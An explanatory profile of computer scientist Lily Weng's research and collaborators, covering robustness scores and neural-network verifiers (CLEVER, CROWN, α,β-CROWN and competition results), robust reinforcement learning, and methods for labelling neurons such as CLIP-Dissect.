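# Lily Weng's influence through students and collaborators

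## Weng's collaborators, students and research problems

Tsui-Wei (Lily) Weng is a computer scientist who studies how far people can trust neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind image recognition, chatbots and most other current AI. Weng earned two degrees in electrical engineering at National Taiwan University, then a PhD at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2020 under Luca Daniel. Weng then spent a year at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, according to a biography on Underline, a site for recorded conference talks. After that, Weng started a research group at the University of California San Diego, whose profile *Lily Weng* lists Weng as an assistant professor in the Halıcıoğlu Data Science Institute.

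Weng's thesis, *Evaluating robustness of neural networks* (2020), deals only with how well networks withstand altered inputs. Weng turned later to explaining what goes on inside them, and Weng's statements of purpose reflect the change. Just before moving to San Diego, Weng wrote on the homepage *Welcome to Tsui-Wei (Lily) Weng's Homepage!* of hoping to make AI systems "more robust, reliable, trustworthy and safer". The university's later profile has nearly the same sentence but adds "explainable".

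When Intel gave Weng its Rising Star Faculty Award, Weng told UC San Diego that with robust and interpretable networks "we address the urgent need for transparent, equitable and reliable AI systems". Weng's examples were diagnostic tools that doctors can follow and cars that have fewer accidents. These are hopes for later use, since the experiments in the early papers described below used standard image collections, video games and simulated robots.

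### The two problems

A neural network turns its input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear step. In many networks that step is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is one unit of a layer. In image networks it is usually one channel, which scans the whole picture for some pattern.

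CROWN, a 2018 method by Weng and four colleagues, computes a distance from an input within which no change can alter a neural network's answer. This proven distance is called a certified lower bound. It is needed for safety because small changes called adversarial perturbations can make a network give the wrong answer. For example, when a car's camera reads a stop sign, someone who knows the network can often make it output "speed limit" by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Engineers can test for this weakness by attacking the network themselves, and a successful attack of size 0.5 proves that the smallest harmful change is no larger than 0.5. But a failed attack does not prove that the network is safe, because a better attack might succeed.

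The other problem is describing in words what a neuron responds to. Suppose one neuron is highly active when a phone files a holiday photo under "beach". The neuron might respond to sand, blue water or parasols, but its activity is only a number and doesn't show which. Researchers show the network a large set of images, record when each neuron is active, and look for what the most activating images have in common. CLIP-Dissect, by Weng and the student Tuomas Oikarinen, automates the naming with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text matches an image.

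Researchers can also build networks that are easier to interpret. A concept bottleneck model first scores concepts that people can name, then predicts from those scores alone. To identify a bird, it might score "red crown" and "long beak", and a user can see which scores led to "woodpecker". Several of Weng's students have built such models.

### Co-authors and students

Huan Zhang, Weng, Pin-Yu Chen, Cho-Jui Hsieh and Daniel wrote CROWN. Zhang and Weng contributed equally, as Zhang (2021) noted in the lecture slides *Efficient and Provable Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. When the group's first joint paper appeared in January 2018, Zhang and Hsieh were at UC Davis; by October they had moved to UCLA. Chen worked at IBM Research, and Weng and Daniel at MIT.

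Zhang was Hsieh's doctoral student and then a postdoctoral researcher under Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon, according to the biography *Huan Zhang*. Weng never supervised Zhang, which matters when assigning credit for the later verifiers. Zhang has been an assistant professor at Illinois since August 2023, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's profile *Huan Zhang*. Zhang's team there develops α,β-CROWN, a verifier that won the field's international competition every year from 2021 to 2025, according to *Huan Zhang*, a page from Schmidt Sciences, which funds part of the work.

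Hsieh is now an associate professor at UCLA, according to UCLA's *Cho-Jui Hsieh*. Chen is a principal research scientist at IBM and leads projects at the lab where Weng spent a year, according to MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Pin-Yu Chen*. Daniel was still in MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department when the group's 2021 paper on reinforcement learning came out.

Among the students, Oikarinen has the longest connection with Weng. Oikarinen's *CV* lists undergraduate research at MIT from 2019 to 2021, a PhD under Weng from September 2021, and a summer at the MIT-IBM lab in 2022. As of May 2025, the dblp bibliography's page *Tuomas P. Oikarinen* listed nine conference papers, seven of them with Weng, and no doctoral thesis.

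Divyansh Srivastava is a student collaborator of Weng's, not one of Weng's doctoral students. The UC San Diego department page *Divyansh Srivastava* lists Zhuowen Tu as faculty adviser. On a 2025 homepage, *About Me*, Srivastava reports being in the second year of a PhD and lists three papers with Weng, from 2023 to 2025. Srivastava's newer work with Tu is about the layout of generated images.

Chung-En Sun brought language models into the group's work. The ACL Anthology's page *Chung-En Sun* includes two 2025 papers with Weng, one on removing particular skills from a language model and the other on training models to produce prompts that break other models' safety rules. Sun was still publishing in 2026, according to the Hugging Face profile *Chung-En, Sun*, which doesn't list a job or a completed degree.

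### CLEVER and the dispute over it

Before CROWN, the same circle of authors tried to estimate robustness instead of proving it. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced a score called CLEVER, short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness. It starts from a real theorem. Let $f_c(x_0)$ be the network's score for the class it chose on input $x_0$, and $f_j(x_0)$ its score for a rival class $j$. Let $L_j$ be the steepest rate at which the gap between the two can change near $x_0$, which mathematicians call a local Lipschitz constant. Then no perturbation smaller than

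$$\beta = \min_{j \neq c} \frac{f_c(x_0) - f_j(x_0)}{L_j}$$

can change the answer, provided it stays inside the region where $L_j$ holds. If "stop sign" leads "speed limit" by 2 points, and the lead can shrink by at most 10 points per unit of distance, the sign is safe from any change to "speed limit" smaller than 0.2.

$L_j$ is hard to compute because it is the largest slope anywhere in a ball around the image. A computer can easily find the slope at any single point, but for the ImageNet photographs in the study the ball has 150,528 dimensions, too many to search exhaustively. CLEVER instead draws random points from the ball, in the paper 500 batches of 1,024, and keeps the steepest slope from each batch. It then uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from shorter records. Under this theory, the maxima of large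 samples follow one of three families of curves, if they settle into a pattern at all. One of these, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper limit. CLEVER fits that curve to the 500 maxima and takes its upper limit as the estimate of $L_j$.

The curve fitted well by a standard statistical test, which failed to reject it for at least 93 percent of images on every network. A good fit doesn't prove that the end point is right, and in some of the paper's results it was wrong. On Inception-v3, a large image classifier, the score exceeded the size of a successful attack on up to 25 percent of the images, so those scores were too high to be lower bounds. Weng and colleagues pointed out that the excess was usually small, and on two other large networks it occurred on no more than 4 percent of images.

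Ian Goodfellow, then at Google Brain, published a sharper objection that April in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, writing that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" (Goodfellow, 2018). Gradient masking is anything that makes a network's slopes useless to an attacker without making the network more robust. In Goodfellow's example, a staircase function rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels before the image reaches a fragile network. The function is flat almost everywhere, so the slope will almost surely be zero at every point CLEVER samples, and CLEVER will rate the fragile network as extremely robust.

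CLEVER's theorem does not cover functions with sudden jumps, such as the staircase, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a very steep ramp to meet the theorem's conditions. Narrowing the ramps makes the chance of sampling any of them arbitrarily small. Rounding in an ordinary computer can have a similar effect by accident, and a user who gets a good score has no warning that it has happened.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in October 2018 with *On Extensions of CLEVER*. They argued that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their network processes its input, and that such a designer can work around a staircase-like rounding step. Because rounding barely changes the image, the designer can run the network on the rounded image and compute the slope as if the rounding step had left the pixels unchanged. The team tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two masking steps, coarser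 colours and JPEG compression. Neither inflated the average score for randomly chosen target classes, which was 0.356 without masking, 0.262 with the coarser colours and 0.278 with JPEG.

This answers the staircase objection when the designer knows the staircase is there. Goodfellow had already written that a user aware of the problem might remove the staircase and get reasonable estimates. The reply's claim that the concerns "can be safely eliminated" goes too far, because it offers no way to detect unintentional masking, and sampling can only produce an estimate, not a guarantee. CROWN avoids the objection by bounding the network's output over the whole region, so its result doesn't depend on which points are sampled.

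### Output bounds in training

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) connects the MIT verification group to Weng's later work on interpretability through its first author, Oikarinen, who was still an MIT undergraduate. Oikarinen wrote it with Weng, Daniel, Alexandre Megretski and Wang Zhang, a mechanical engineer at MIT. The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2021.

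In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, such as points in a video game. A common type of agent, the deep Q-network (DQN), takes the screen image as input and computes a Q-value for each possible action, which estimates future reward. It then takes the action with the highest Q-value. A small change to the image can reorder these values and make the agent play very badly.

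The paper's method, RADIAL, computes bounds on the Q-values during training. For every action it finds a lowest and a highest value that the forecast could take under any perturbation up to a chosen size $\epsilon$. If the lowest value for the chosen action $a$ lies above the highest value for every other action, no perturbation of that size can change what the agent does. RADIAL adds a penalty to the usual training loss wherever the ranges overlap:

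$$L_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_y Q_{\text{diff}}(y)\cdot\max\big(0,\ \overline{Q}(y) - \underline{Q}(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}Q_{\text{diff}}(y)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\overline{Q}$ and $\underline{Q}$ are the upper and lower bounds, and $Q_{\text{diff}}(y)$ is how much worse action $y$ is than $a$ on the unaltered screen. Suppose "up" has a Q-value of 10 and could fall to 8, while "down" has 4 and could rise to 9. The ranges overlap by 1, the formula adds a margin of 3, and the weight is 6, so the penalty is 6 × (1 + 3) = 24. If "down" had a Q-value of 9.9, the weight would be only 0.1, because swapping two almost equally good moves does the agent little harm.

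Training needs the bounds repeatedly, so Oikarinen and colleagues computed them with interval bound propagation, which carries a lowest and a highest value for each neuron forward through the layers and takes less computation than CROWN. They noted that other certification methods would also work but would need more computation. The idea of bounding outputs thus came to RADIAL from the verification work, as did some of the researchers.

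The main rival in the experiments, SA-DQN, was the work of Huan Zhang, Hsieh and others. These are average scores on the Atari game RoadRunner, where 1/255 is one step on the usual scale of pixel brightness:

| Agent | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |

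RADIAL also trained faster, in 17 hours compared with 35. But on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, an agent with no robust training outperformed both robust methods under small and medium attacks. The paper also avoids calling the method a "certified defense", the usual name in the field, because this kind of training gives no certificate for inputs the agent has not yet seen. It warns that the method covers only small numerical changes to the input and not, for example, changes to the environment.

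### Four kinds of link

Researchers outside the group that made RADIAL have reused it. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) builds on RADIAL's version of the DQN and adopts its overlap penalty. Reuse here means running, extending or reimplementing a tool, and it is the clearest sign that work was useful to people with no tie to its makers. A citation count would not separate reuse from the other relationships in RADIAL's later history.

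Comparing against a method is weaker evidence of influence than adopting it, and the comparison can even count against the method. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) tested RADIAL agents under compression artifacts and changes in brightness, contrast and rotation, and found that ordinary agents withstood these better. The result confirms the limit that RADIAL's developers had stated, but obtaining it didn't require anyone to adopt the method.

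Weng is usually a co-author and adviser on her students' work, such as CLIP-Dissect, so her connection is direct even though the student may have done most of it. Crediting her for work by former co-authors requires more care. Chen and Hsieh published a textbook, *Adversarial Robustness for Machine Learning*, in 2022, and *Pin-Yu Chen's Webpage* does not list Weng as an author. Zhang's α,β-CROWN grew out of a method that Weng helped invent, but Zhang was an equal inventor of that method and later led the team that built the verifier.

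## How CROWN works and how later verifiers use it

CROWN computes a lower bound on the margin, the same gap CLEVER uses: the chosen class's score minus a rival's. The bound holds for every input within some distance of the original. Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced the method in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). They explained that it computes a bound because finding the exact smallest harmful change to a ReLU network's input is an NP-complete problem, so no known method solves it quickly for every network. Reluplex, an exact solver from 2017, could take several hours on a network with only 300 neurons.

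The method trades accuracy for speed, so the bound can be too low. The network is safe at that distance if the bound is above zero. If the bound is below zero, the network may be safe or unsafe, and finding out requires a tighter bound or a successful attack.

### Bounding the margin with straight lines

Without its ReLUs, a network would be a linear function, whose minimum over a region is easy to compute. CROWN therefore bounds each ReLU above and below with straight lines and propagates these bounds back to the input, a method called linear bound propagation.

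It begins by finding the lowest value $l$ and the highest value $u$ that each neuron's input $y$ can take. If $l$ is at least zero, the ReLU just passes $y$ on, and if $u$ is at most zero, it always outputs zero. A single line describes both cases exactly. Only a neuron whose range crosses zero needs an approximation:

$$\alpha y \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(y) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(y-l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

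The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the range. Any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line. CROWN picks 1 if $u$ is at least as large as $|l|$ and 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU.

CROWN then works backwards from the output. The margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons. To get a lower bound, CROWN replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its lower line and each neuron that has a negative weight with its upper line. This leaves a linear expression in the layer before, where CROWN repeats the step until only the input $x$ remains. The margin is then at least $w \cdot x + b$ for some weights $w$ and constant $b$, and the lowest value of that expression within distance $\epsilon$ of the original input $x_0$ has a closed form:

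$$w \cdot x_0 + b - \epsilon \lVert w \rVert_q$$

The last term depends on the distance measure. If each pixel can change by up to $\epsilon$, then $\lVert w \rVert_q$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

CROWN computes the ranges $l$ and $u$ with the same procedure, one layer at a time. It finds the radius by binary search, trying a larger $\epsilon$ if the margin's bound is above zero and a smaller one if not. The largest $\epsilon$ that passes is the certified lower bound.

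A network with a single input $x$ between −1 and 1 shows why the choice of lines matters. Let its margin be

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x+2) + 1.7$$

Interval arithmetic, which RADIAL used in training, bounds the two neurons separately. The first outputs at least 0 and the second at most 3, so the margin is at least 0 − 3 + 1.7 = −1.3. This bound is too pessimistic because the second neuron reaches 3 only at $x = 1$, where the first outputs 1.5.

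CROWN expresses each neuron's bounds in terms of $x$. The second neuron's input is always positive, so its output is exactly $x+2$. The first neuron's input runs from −0.5 to 1.5, so CROWN's rule picks slope 1 and the lower line $x+0.5$. The lower bound on the margin is $(x+0.5) - (x+2) + 1.7 = 0.2$. The $x$ terms cancel, so the margin is at least 0.2 everywhere, which is also its true minimum in this case.

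Fast-Lin, which Weng, Zhang and six others published earlier in 2018, follows the same steps but gives both lines the same slope. For the first neuron that slope is 1.5/2 = 0.75, and the bound becomes $0.075 - 0.25x$. This falls to −0.175 at $x = 1$, so Fast-Lin can't certify this network, although CROWN can. Fast-Lin is the special case of CROWN in which $\alpha$ always equals the slope of the upper line.

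Separate lines also let CROWN handle activations other than the ReLU, the only one Fast-Lin supports. CROWN needs only two lines that enclose the activation function, and Zhang and colleagues derived them for the smooth functions tanh, sigmoid and arctan. Certifying networks with these activations took about 20 percent more time.

### Gains over Fast-Lin

Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin on 100 test images per network. On a 4-layer network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, CROWN's certified lower bounds were 19 to 21 percent larger on average, depending on the measure of distance. On a 7-layer network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they were 26 percent larger. Zhang and colleagues write that CROWN needs less than twice the computation of Fast-Lin, but their timings for the MNIST network show up to 2.3 times, 3.6 seconds against 1.5. CROWN could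 still handle larger networks, taking about a minute on one processor core for a CIFAR-10 network with more than 10,000 neurons.

The proven distances were small. When every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image could change, the average rose from 0.00134 to 0.00169. If brightness spans a range of 1, even the larger average is less than half of one of the usual 255 steps.

Weng later co-wrote three extensions, published in 2019. CNN-Cert adapts the bounds to convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, and POPQORN adapts them to recurrent networks, which process sequences. PROVEN bounds the probability of a wrong answer when the perturbation is random.

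### From CROWN to α,β-CROWN

Zhang and a changing group of colleagues turned CROWN into a general verifier. It is built on auto_LiRPA, a software library that applies linear bound propagation to almost any arrangement of layers. The library handles convolutional and recurrent networks, which CNN-Cert and POPQORN had covered separately, as well as transformers, the design behind current language models. It runs on graphics processors (GPUs).

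α-CROWN replaces the fixed rule for the lower slope with a search. The rule keeps an area small at each neuron, which doesn't always give the best bound on the margin. Suppose the margin in the example were

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x+2) + 2.5$$

The first neuron's input now runs from −1.2 to 0.8, so CROWN picks slope 0 and gets a bound of −0.5. Slope 1 would have given 0.3, which is enough for a proof. α-CROWN starts from CROWN's slopes and adjusts them by gradient ascent, taking small steps in the direction that raises the bound. The bound is correct wherever the search stops, because every slope between 0 and 1 is valid.

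In larger networks, even the best slopes often leave the bound below zero. β-CROWN adds branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each until all are settled. A natural way to split is by whether a neuron's input is positive or negative, since the ReLU is a single line in either case. In the modified example, the positive case gives 0.3 at once. In the negative case, the first neuron outputs zero and the margin is $0.5 - x$, which could be as low as −0.5 over the whole range from −1 to 1. But this case only includes $x$ up to 0.2, and the bound has to account for that limit.

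β-CROWN does so by adding a term $\beta(x - 0.2)$ with $\beta \ge 0$. In this case the term is never positive, so adding it can only lower the expression, and the result is still a valid lower bound. With $\beta = 1$ the $x$ terms cancel and the bound is 0.3. The verifier searches for good values of $\beta$ as it does for the slopes. Earlier branch-and-bound verifiers handed each case to a linear programming solver, and *Beta-CROWN* reports speeds up to a thousand times higher than theirs. Branch and bound itself was not new: Rudy Bunel and colleagues had studied it for neural networks in 2018.

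GCP-CROWN and BICCOS add cutting planes. These extra inequalities hold for every combination of neuron outputs the network can produce, but exclude some impossible combinations that the straight lines allow. GCP-CROWN made it possible to use them in bound propagation, and BICCOS derives new ones from cases that branch and bound has already settled. GenBaB extends branch and bound to activations other than ReLU.

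The main improvement of 2025 was *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues. It uses linear constraints to cut away parts of the input region that no longer need checking. In the example, it could shrink the range in the negative case to between −1 and 0.2, then recompute the bounds on that smaller range. The team reported that this cut both the problem size and the running time by more than half on one family of control problems.

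Weng is not listed as a member of the competition teams. The 2021 award certificate (VNN-COMP, 2021) lists nine team members from four universities, including Zhang and Hsieh. By 2025 the team had eight members, all at Illinois, and Zhang was the only one who had worked on CROWN. *Clip-and-Verify* has five authors, who were also all at Illinois.

### Results in the verification competition

VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, runs every tool on machines of equal cost. Each task has a network, a property to check and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark (a set of related tasks) gets 100.

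Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, reported these results for the main track:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN's score | 1566.9 | 2344.0 |
| Highest possible score | 1600 | 2400 |
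| Runner-up | NeuralSAT, 1430.2 | Vibecheck, 2278.6 |
| Tasks settled by α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 3,164 |
| Wrong results by α,β-CROWN | none | 1 |

α,β-CROWN's 2025 score was so close to the maximum that the tool must have been best or nearly best on every benchmark in the main track. The benchmarks its own team proposed, at least seven of the 25, therefore don't fully explain its win.

Kaulen and colleagues remarked that the best tools seemed to be converging on GPU-based linear bound propagation combined with branch and bound. The 2026 organisers reached the same conclusion. That year's runner-up, Vibecheck, uses this approach. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and it came within 3 percent of α,β-CROWN's score with no wrong results listed. It uses what its developers call "α-CROWN-style slope optimization".

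### What size of network the tools can handle

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. α,β-CROWN's total implies that it settled at least some of the 18 VGG-16 tasks. These tasks can be easier than the network's size suggests, because some change only a single pixel and a tool can also score by finding a counterexample.

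A better guide is a test in which an attacker may change every pixel. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers, with 10,000 test images for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. These networks had been through special training that makes them easier to certify. Ladner and colleagues give the results:

| Images and allowed change per pixel | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and certified | Timed out |
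|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

The certified changes are far larger than those of 2018, though much of the improvement comes from the training rather than the verifier. Network size is still a problem. Widening the first network made it slightly more accurate but more than doubled the share of timeouts, and the competition's vision transformers for classifying photographs have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters.

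Small networks have become much easier to verify. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Some of its properties originally took days to check, but the competition now allows 116 seconds for each.

### Reuse outside Zhang's group

Several of α,β-CROWN's rivals use software from Zhang's line of work. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, note that NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, computes its bounds with auto_LiRPA. The top two tools of 2025, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, therefore used the same library.

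Kaulen also built a deliberately basic verifier on auto_LiRPA, called SuperSimple. It attacks the network, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if neither proves the property. In 2026 it proved 544 properties, against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. The gap roughly shows what branch and bound and the later refinements add, but it overstates their effect because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and took part in fewer benchmarks.

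Other outsiders have reimplemented the methods. LeCates and Wu, at Amherst College, built Luna in C++ because auto_LiRPA is written in Python and many verifiers are not. On CPUs, Luna finished 1,974 of 2,004 tasks within five minutes each, compared with 1,887 for auto_LiRPA. On GPUs, both finished every task, and Luna was usually two to three times as fast. Its bounds were tighter on five of 11 benchmarks, equal on four and very slightly looser on two. Like α-CROWN, Luna takes its starting slopes from the original 2018 CROWN method.

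Max Peeperkorn and Elena Botoeva at the University of Kent reimplemented α-CROWN and β-CROWN in Bright, which came seventh in 2026. Andrew Yates also reimplemented them, using Rust, in alabsystems' *ny*. Its project page describes it as "Inspired by alpha-beta-CROWN" and as unfinished research software.

Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the proofs from most of these tools hold only if rounding errors don't matter, as LeCates and Wu acknowledge for Luna and other leading verifiers. *ny* addresses this weakness for some simple ReLU networks by recomputing the CROWN bound in exact fractions and writing out a certificate that a separate program can check.

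Commercial software also supports α,β-CROWN, the verifier from Zhang's group. MathWorks offers an add-on that lets users of MATLAB, its engineering package, run the α,β-CROWN code on their own networks. This is the clearest sign that the verifier has users beyond the researchers who build competing verifiers.

### DeepPoly and the claim of descent

Some tools use the same kind of bounds as CROWN but were not derived from it. In January 2019, weeks after CROWN appeared at NeurIPS, Gagandeep Singh and colleagues at ETH Zurich published DeepPoly. Like CROWN, DeepPoly encloses each ReLU between two lines and substitutes backwards to the input, and LeCates and Wu treat the two analyses as equivalent. The dates suggest the groups worked independently.

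Backward substitution with straight lines is therefore weak evidence that a verifier derives from CROWN. The developers of nnenum, a verifier from Stony Brook, described its line bounds in 2025 as similar to "the DeepPoly method or the CROWN approach", so the origin of those bounds is unclear. Optimised slopes and β terms are better evidence, because they came from Zhang and colleagues after 2018. Luna, Bright, *ny* and Vibecheck all use at least one of these, and NeuralSAT and SuperSimple run auto_LiRPA itself.

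α,β-CROWN clearly builds on CROWN, since the team's own account of the verifier begins with it. But DeepPoly could have been the starting point for the same improvements. Without CROWN, verifiers would probably still have had nearly the same bounds by early 2019.

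## How CLIP-Dissect labels neurons and how others have used and tested it

CLIP-Dissect labels each neuron in an image network with the word that best fits the images that activate it most. Oikarinen and Weng (2022) introduced the method in *CLIP-Dissect*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2023. Two earlier methods also labeled neurons, but people had to label data for them first.

Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues published in 2017, labels neurons using Broden, a collection of images whose pixels are labelled with the concepts they show. For each neuron, the method marks the image regions with the strongest 0.5 percent of activity and looks for a concept whose labelled regions overlap with them. The overlap score is their shared area divided by the total area they cover together, and a concept must score above 0.04 to become the neuron's label. The method can only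 assign concepts that Broden includes, and adding a concept requires labelling more pixels.

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, a 2022 paper by Evan Hernandez and colleagues, introduced MILAN, which writes free-form descriptions of neurons instead of choosing from a list. Hernandez's team trained a captioning model on people's descriptions of 20,000 neurons, and the model describes a new neuron from the 15 images that activate it most. Weng's group found that the descriptions often got worse on networks unlike those in the training data.

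CLIP-Dissect doesn't need pixel labels or a new model, because OpenAI had already trained CLIP on a very large number of images paired with text. A user can supply any unlabelled images and any list of candidate words. Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words.

### Matching words to neurons

CLIP-Dissect first uses CLIP to score how well every candidate word matches every probing image. It then runs the same images through the network under study and records each neuron's activity, averaged over each image. For each neuron, it picks the word whose scores best match that activity.

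The simplest way to compare the scores with the neuron's activity is cosine similarity, which measures whether they rise and fall together across all the images. It did badly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng got the best results with a formula called soft weighted pointwise mutual information (SoftWPMI), which uses only the images that activate the neuron most.

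Let $p(t\mid x)$ be the probability CLIP gives to word $t$ for image $x$ when it divides a total of 1 among all the candidate words. Let $w(x)$ be the image's weight, meaning how likely the image is to belong to the neuron's top set. The score for word $t$ is

$$\sum_x \log\big(1 + w(x)\,(p(t\mid x) - 1)\big) \;-\; \lambda \log p(t)$$

The sum is the logarithm of a product with one factor per image. An image with weight 1 contributes a factor of $p(t\mid x)$, and an image with weight 0 contributes a factor of 1. The second term penalizes words that fit almost any neuron. In that term, $p(t)$ is the average of the same product over all neurons in the layer. Oikarinen and Weng set $\lambda$ to 1, so subtracting the term is equivalent to dividing the product by that average.

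Suppose two images belong to a neuron's top set, with weights 1 and 0.5. CLIP gives "dog" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for these images, and "terrier" 0.3 and 0.2. For "dog", the first image contributes 0.6 and the second contributes 1 + 0.5 × (0.4 − 1) = 0.7, so the product is 0.42. For "terrier", the product is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. If many neurons in the layer respond to dogs, the background rates might be 0.6 for "dog" and 0.15 for "terrier". Dividing each product by its background rate gives 0.7 for "dog" and 1.2 for "terrier", so the neuron gets the label "terrier".

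In the real method, the weights fall from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the 100th, and are zero for all others. Each factor is at least 1 minus its weight, so one image that doesn't fit can't rule out a word, as it could if all the weights were exactly 1.

### Early results and stated limits

Each neuron in a classifier's final layer stands for one class, so its correct label is known. Oikarinen and Weng used this to test CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, with the 1,000 ImageNet class names as candidate labels. CLIP-Dissect labeled 95.0 percent of the neurons correctly with SoftWPMI and 15.9 percent with cosine similarity. SoftWPMI's accuracy fell to 46.2 percent when the probing images were the small photographs of CIFAR-100.

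Using images from CIFAR-100, which has no pictures of dogs or birds, CLIP-Dissect found the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It identified two heron neurons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Network Dissection could not have done this because its overlap score is zero for any concept missing from the images.

In a comparison on a network trained to recognize scenes, CLIP-Dissect named 58 percent of 267 final-layer neurons correctly, and Network Dissection named 44 percent. Both used Broden's images and list of concepts, but only Network Dissection used its pixel labels. CLIP-Dissect was also faster, labelling five layers of ResNet-50 in 3 minutes 50 seconds, while MILAN took 55 minutes and Network Dissection took more than four hours.

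Labels for hidden neurons are harder to judge because these neurons have no known correct label. Two evaluators judged whether the labels of 500 random neurons matched the ten images that most activated each one. Oikarinen and Weng report a good match for 65.5 percent, an average score that counts "maybe" as half a match. The score ranged from 41 percent in one middle layer to 81.5 percent in the first layer of ResNet-50. In a larger study, crowd workers rated the labels 3.57 out of 5 on average and randomly chosen words 2.61, so part of the rating reflects the workers' leniency.

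The paper describes several of the method's weaknesses. CLIP-Dissect averages a neuron's activity over the whole image, which discards the location of the response and makes simple patterns hard to label. It labeled one neuron that probably detects stripes "zebra" and missed another that responds to white backgrounds. The method also works only where CLIP does, so it may fail on specialized material such as astronomical images. A single word can't describe a neuron that does different things at different levels of activity.

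### Follow-up methods from Weng's group

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) introduces Describe-and-Dissect, which replaces CLIP-Dissect's word list with generated descriptions. The method first expands the set of probing images with crops of the regions where the neuron is most active. A captioning model describes the images that activate the neuron most, and GPT-3.5 writes five candidate descriptions based on what the captions have in common. An image generator then makes ten pictures for each candidate, and the method chooses a description mainly by how strongly its pictures activate the neuron.

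Crowd workers chose Describe-and-Dissect's description as the best of four for 51 percent of ResNet-50 neurons, compared with 23 percent for CLIP-Dissect. The workers judged all four methods on top images that Describe-and-Dissect had selected, which may have helped it a little.

A plausible label can be misleading, as Bai and colleagues' application of CLIP-Dissect to satellite images shows. In the last block of a land-cover classifier, 42 percent of the neurons had labels related to "fishing". Removing all of them did not change the accuracy on any of the ten classes, and Bai and colleagues concluded that the neurons were irrelevant to the task. The neurons may have been inactive on satellite images, in which case "fishing" doesn't describe anything the classifier does.

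Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, questioned the focus on a neuron's most activating images. They set each neuron in ResNet-50 to zero and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. The top 100 images, the number CLIP-Dissect uses, accounted for only 1.5 percent of a neuron's total effect, though that is more than seven times their share of the images.

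Their alternative describes a neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, fitted to its whole range of activity. One neuron's formula begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. The same neuron also responds, more weakly, to dog-like animals, but a label based only on the images that activate it most would miss this.

To score an explanation, Oikarinen and Weng used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to predict the neuron's activity on new images from the explanation alone. They then measured the correlation between predicted and real activity. The weighted sums scored about twice as high as CLIP-Dissect's single words. The test somewhat favours the weighted sums because another SigLIP model helped produce them, but they still scored higher when a model from a different family made the predictions.

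Even so, the predictions could not replace the neuron's actual activity. On a scale where 0 means no better than always using the neuron's average activity and 1 means perfect prediction, the weighted sums scored 0.07 and CLIP-Dissect scored 0.02.

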